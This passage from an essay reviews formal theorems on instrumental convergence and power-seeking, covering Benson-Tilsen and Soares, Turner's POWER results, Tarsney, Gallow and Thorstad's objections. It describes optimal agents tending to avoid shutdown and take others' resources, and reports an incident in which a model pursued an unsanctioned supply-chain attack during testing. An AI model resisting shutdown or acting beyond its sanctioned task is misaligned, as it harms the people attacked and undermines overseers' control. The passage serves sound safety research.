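Thorstad also lets the agent burn only 1s, whereas in the original model it can burn 0s too. Suppose that *h* is 0000 with a very large weight, the agent has no stored energy, and no unburned bits remain elsewhere. The original agent burns two bits to set the other two, leaving 11XX. Thorstad's agent has nothing to burn, so it leaves *h* unchanged. The objection still applies to the original model, because designers could reward something other than 1s and could include a record of past damage in the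 final state. The other four objections don't depend on either change, though summing over time makes the model look more like the reinforcement learning that Thorstad considers too simple.

The threat would be small if engineers could easily fix it, and Thorstad suggests some fixes. One is to bound the agent's utility or make the agent averse to risk. Neither does much in this model, because its world is finite, which already bounds utility, and deterministic, so there is no risk. Another is to have the agent estimate the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, then either multiply the act's utility by that probability or rule the act out if the probability is below some threshold. Multiplying gives an act with negative utility a better score the more catastrophic it looks. The threshold is more promising, but it applies to each act separately, and a long plan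 can ruin a region through steps that each look harmless. An agent that searches every possible plan would also find any harmful plan that passes because the agent misjudged what humans would think of it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe two ways to avoid the danger: build systems that don't maximize, under headings such as "limited optimization" and "domesticity", or choose goals that give the agent the right incentives in *h*. They call a powerful, autonomous maximizer untenable if its goal leaves out much of what humans value. They also warn that limited optimization is less simple than it sounds, because an agent content with any plan above some threshold of utility might reach that threshold by building a powerful maximizer. These points suggest that the problem is hard, but they do not show that every simple fix fails, which is what Thorstad asks for.

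The last objection concerns amorality, the assumption that the agent neither recognizes nor responds to the reasons why its trade-offs are wrong. Thorstad adds a dilemma: if the trade-offs are not wrong, then on some recent definitions the result is not an existential catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can set the dilemma aside, because they claim only that the outcome would be bad for humans. The main objection is harder to answer. Thorstad notes that existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would lack moral understanding. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

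A model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it will do. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action against real people and organisations during tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The attack does not show that the model maximizes a utility function, because a trained habit of completing the assigned task could produce the same behaviour.

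## How later power-seeking theorems differ

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) hold the environment fixed, vary the goal, and ask which actions are optimal for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose paper Alexander Turner had summarized as a student in 2018, did not work out how many goals make it best to gather resources. Turner and his colleagues also replace regions and resources with "power", meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

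### Markov decision processes and POWER

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step, the current state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent's earlier history makes no difference. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The agent multiplies a reward *k* steps away by γ^k, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. A policy specifies an action for every state, and V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted total that the best policy earns from state s. Turner and colleagues define

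POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average is over a distribution D of reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the reward of its current state. The factor in front converts the remaining total into an average reward per step.

Turner illustrates the idea with a small world of five states. From the start, the agent can take candy and keep it forever, or it can wait. If it waits, it then chooses between chocolate and a hug, and keeps that forever. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent with the candy gets the candy's reward at every later step, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that has waited can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. Waiting therefore leads to more POWER at every discount rate.

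How often waiting is optimal depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the candy with the waiting state, and each is better for half of reward functions. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Each of the three end states is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

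### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of 2/3 comes from one particular distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by taking any assignment of rewards to states and counting the ways to rearrange it. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, whatever the original assignment, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. In the candy world, five different rewards can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. A very patient agent does best by ending at candy in 40 of them and by waiting to reach a better end state in the other 80.

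Their Proposition 6.9 applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after another. In a copy, the states may have different names but everything else matches, including the timing. If the agent cannot reach the same states by some other route, the action with more futures leads to at least as much POWER, and is optimal at least as often, for most reward functions and at every discount rate. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states. If the action with fewer futures does better under a reward function, the other action does better under the swapped version. Each reward function has its own swapped version, so the action with more futures does better under at least as many reward functions as the other action does.

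The condition is strict enough that even the candy world fails it, because the candy is one step away while the chocolate and the hug are two steps away. If the agent had to queue for one step to get the candy, all three would be two steps away and the proposition would apply.

Corollary 6.14 avoids the problem of timing by considering an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. If the agent could stay for ever in any of at least three states, then for each of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which modellers often represent as a state the agent can never leave. For most reward functions, the agent therefore does best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, the same reasoning favours staying alive even for reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

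However, the definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action leading to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3.

### The two models side by side

| | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Turner and colleagues |
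|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | One utility function at a time: a sum over regions, applied to the final state | Every reward function over states, counted by permutation, with reward at each step |
| Environment | Deterministic, with independent regions and a pool of items | Any finite Markov decision process with the required symmetries; chance allowed |
| What the agent seeks | Items from a region | States from which it could achieve many goals |
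| Effect on others | The agent takes something from region *h* | A conjecture only |

The two approaches are hard to combine. Suppose a universe has two regions with ten states each, giving 100 joint states. An arbitrary utility function over the joint states has 100 independent values, but one that is a sum over regions has only 19. Turner's count therefore covers many more goals, but almost none of them have the indifference to *h* that Theorem 2 requires.

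In the 2016 paper's model, utility depends only on the states of the regions, and resources matter because they limit which actions the agent can take. Turner misdescribes the model when he says it assumes utility functions that depend on resources and asks why an AI's utility function should. He is right, though, that the paper has to stipulate what resources are. In a Markov decision process, the modeller need not list money separately as a resource, because it counts as one if having it puts the agent in a state with more POWER.

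The older model is more informative about what happens to other people. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open. They only conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do derive that an agent will take resources from a region, but only in the weak sense that it performs at least one non-null action there.

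### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* concern optimal policies, which real systems rarely learn. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a decision-making procedure can tend to seek power without being optimal, as long as it is "retargetable". This roughly means that changing its parameters, such as its goal, can redirect it to other outcomes. If more of the possible outcomes require keeping options open, most parameter settings lead the procedure to keep them open.

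In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar study how training affects power-seeking. They consider only goals consistent with the rewards a system received in training, and assume that it learns one of these at random. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that such a system is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice.

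Turner has since become more doubtful about applying this kind of theorem to trained systems, and now calls it a misconception that a reward function specifies an AI's goal. Turner now thinks reward often acts more like a learning rate, which determines how strongly each piece of training experience changes the system. A system trained on a reward function may not be trying to maximize it, so a theorem about what would maximize it may not describe the system's behavior.

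### Power as a set of attainable outcomes

Tarsney, who finds the regional setup too specific, also objects that this family of theorems assumes an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. That is true of Turner's model but not of the 2016 model, whose agent values only the final state. In Tarsney's own framework, too, the utility function ranks only final outcomes. The framework uses finite decision trees to represent the agent's choices and chance events. At each point in a tree, the agent's possible strategies give it a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) to choose from, and Tarsney compares power by comparing these sets.

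In Proposition 1, one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. Suppose one position guarantees outcome A and the other allows a choice between A and B. Half of all random agents prefer B and choose the second position. The rest get A either way and pick either position with equal probability, so three quarters of all agents choose the second position.

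Proposition 2 requires the larger set to extend the smaller one in every direction. For example, one position might give three outcomes equal chances, while a second offers the same chances but also lets the agent move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one of these outcomes to another then chooses the second position, and would accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet either condition, because most close off some possibilities.

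Taking resources from *h* is a choice of this kind. In the earlier Bit Universe example, with *h* at 1010 and *a* at 0000, suppose the agent must decide at the start whether it will ever burn a bit of *h*. If the outcome includes the state of *h*, the two options have no outcomes in common, because a burned bit never recovers. Neither set contains the other, so Proposition 1 does not apply. If the agent is indifferent to *h*, the outcome can be reduced to the final state of *a*. Burning *h* then enlarges the set of attainable outcomes, because the agent can reach new states of *a*, such as 1111, and can still reach all the others by leaving the extra energy unused.

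Region *a* has 81 possible final states. Using only its own energy, the agent can reach the 50 that have at least as many Xs as 1s, and with energy from *h* it can reach all 81. If the agent's goal assigns these states random values, without ties, the chance that its best state needs energy from *h* is 31 in 81, or about 38%. Otherwise, the agent loses nothing by leaving *h* alone. If *a* starts as all 0s, this chance stays below half however long *a* is, because swapping the 1s and Xs turns any state that needs outside energy into one that doesn't. The agents in the original Bit Universe draw on *h* so readily because they all value 1s, which take energy to make.

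Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose in every case. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two outcomes and dislikes the third prefers the first position, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only a 4/5 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 3/5 chance of that outcome instead of 1/2. POWER ranks every pair of states, but only relative to a chosen distribution of reward functions.

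Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. But power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings. In the Bit Universe, by contrast, once the agent has burned a bit of *h* for energy, nobody can use it again.

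### Gallow's shorter list

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random but finds much less convergence. Gallow assumes that every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, that each value is as likely to be above this average as below it by any given amount, and that the values are independent. For any two plans, the agent is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. Three biases remain:

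- The agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is an average of four values, so it is rarely extreme. An act with a certain result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. (Gallow proves this for normally distributed values.)
- The agent tends to favour acts that allow more choices later.
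- In many decisions, it tends to keep its present desires.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. A bias towards having more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe exit or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same offer again each time it survives. All else being equal, an agent with random desires will tend to prefer playing, because more possible choices follow. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions the third bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow claims only better than even odds that an agent will favour preserving them, so both may be right.

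Gallow disagrees with the earlier theorems partly about what counts as an outcome. Gallow observes that the 2016 paper and Turner's both start from "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome. Gallow thinks real agents face "grand world" decisions, in which the outcome includes the act itself and the agent may care about it. No act's outcomes can then include another's, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply. Assuming that the agent is indifferent to *h* turns the decision back into a small world one.

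A reader raised a good objection to an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* that was posted for comment. The result about pairs compares complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Nearly every best plan could begin by improving technology even if, between any two plans, the agent was equally likely to prefer either. The candy world supports this objection, since either of any two end states is equally likely to rank above the other, yet two of the three plans begin with waiting. Gallow had already replied to an earlier version of the objection. The reply was that power-seeking plans are more numerous but leave more to chance, and that it is hard to know which effect would be larger. The second effect disappears in a deterministic model like the 2016 one.

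### Objections to counting goals

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that are each a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The same effect appears in the candy world if a shop with eight flavours replaces the candy. Only two of the ten end states then require waiting, so the share of reward functions that favour waiting falls from 2/3 to 1/5.

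Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, they can no longer infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state. A defender could take the second option and count only differences that an agent might plausibly care about. That seems reasonable, but it requires a view about which goals are plausible, and counting permutations was appealing because it seemed not to require one. This objection does not apply to the 2016 theorems, because they do not count goals. An extra region of sheep-counting states would not stop an agent from using *h* for something it valued elsewhere.

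Thorstad also argues that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most permutations of its values would make it resist shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such permutations matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them as its values, and Thorstad doubts that it could. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Listing more crimes adds permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make the helper more likely to commit one.

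Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is right that a count of permutations is not a probability, but the comparison with the old lady assumes an agent whose upbringing reliably gave it decent values, and the dispute is about whether training does this for AI systems. Krakovna and Kramar's approach offers a better reply because it counts only goals that fit the training rewards, which a system could more plausibly have learned. It still assumes that the system is equally likely to learn any of these goals, and Thorstad could answer that training on human moral judgements favours the harmless ones.
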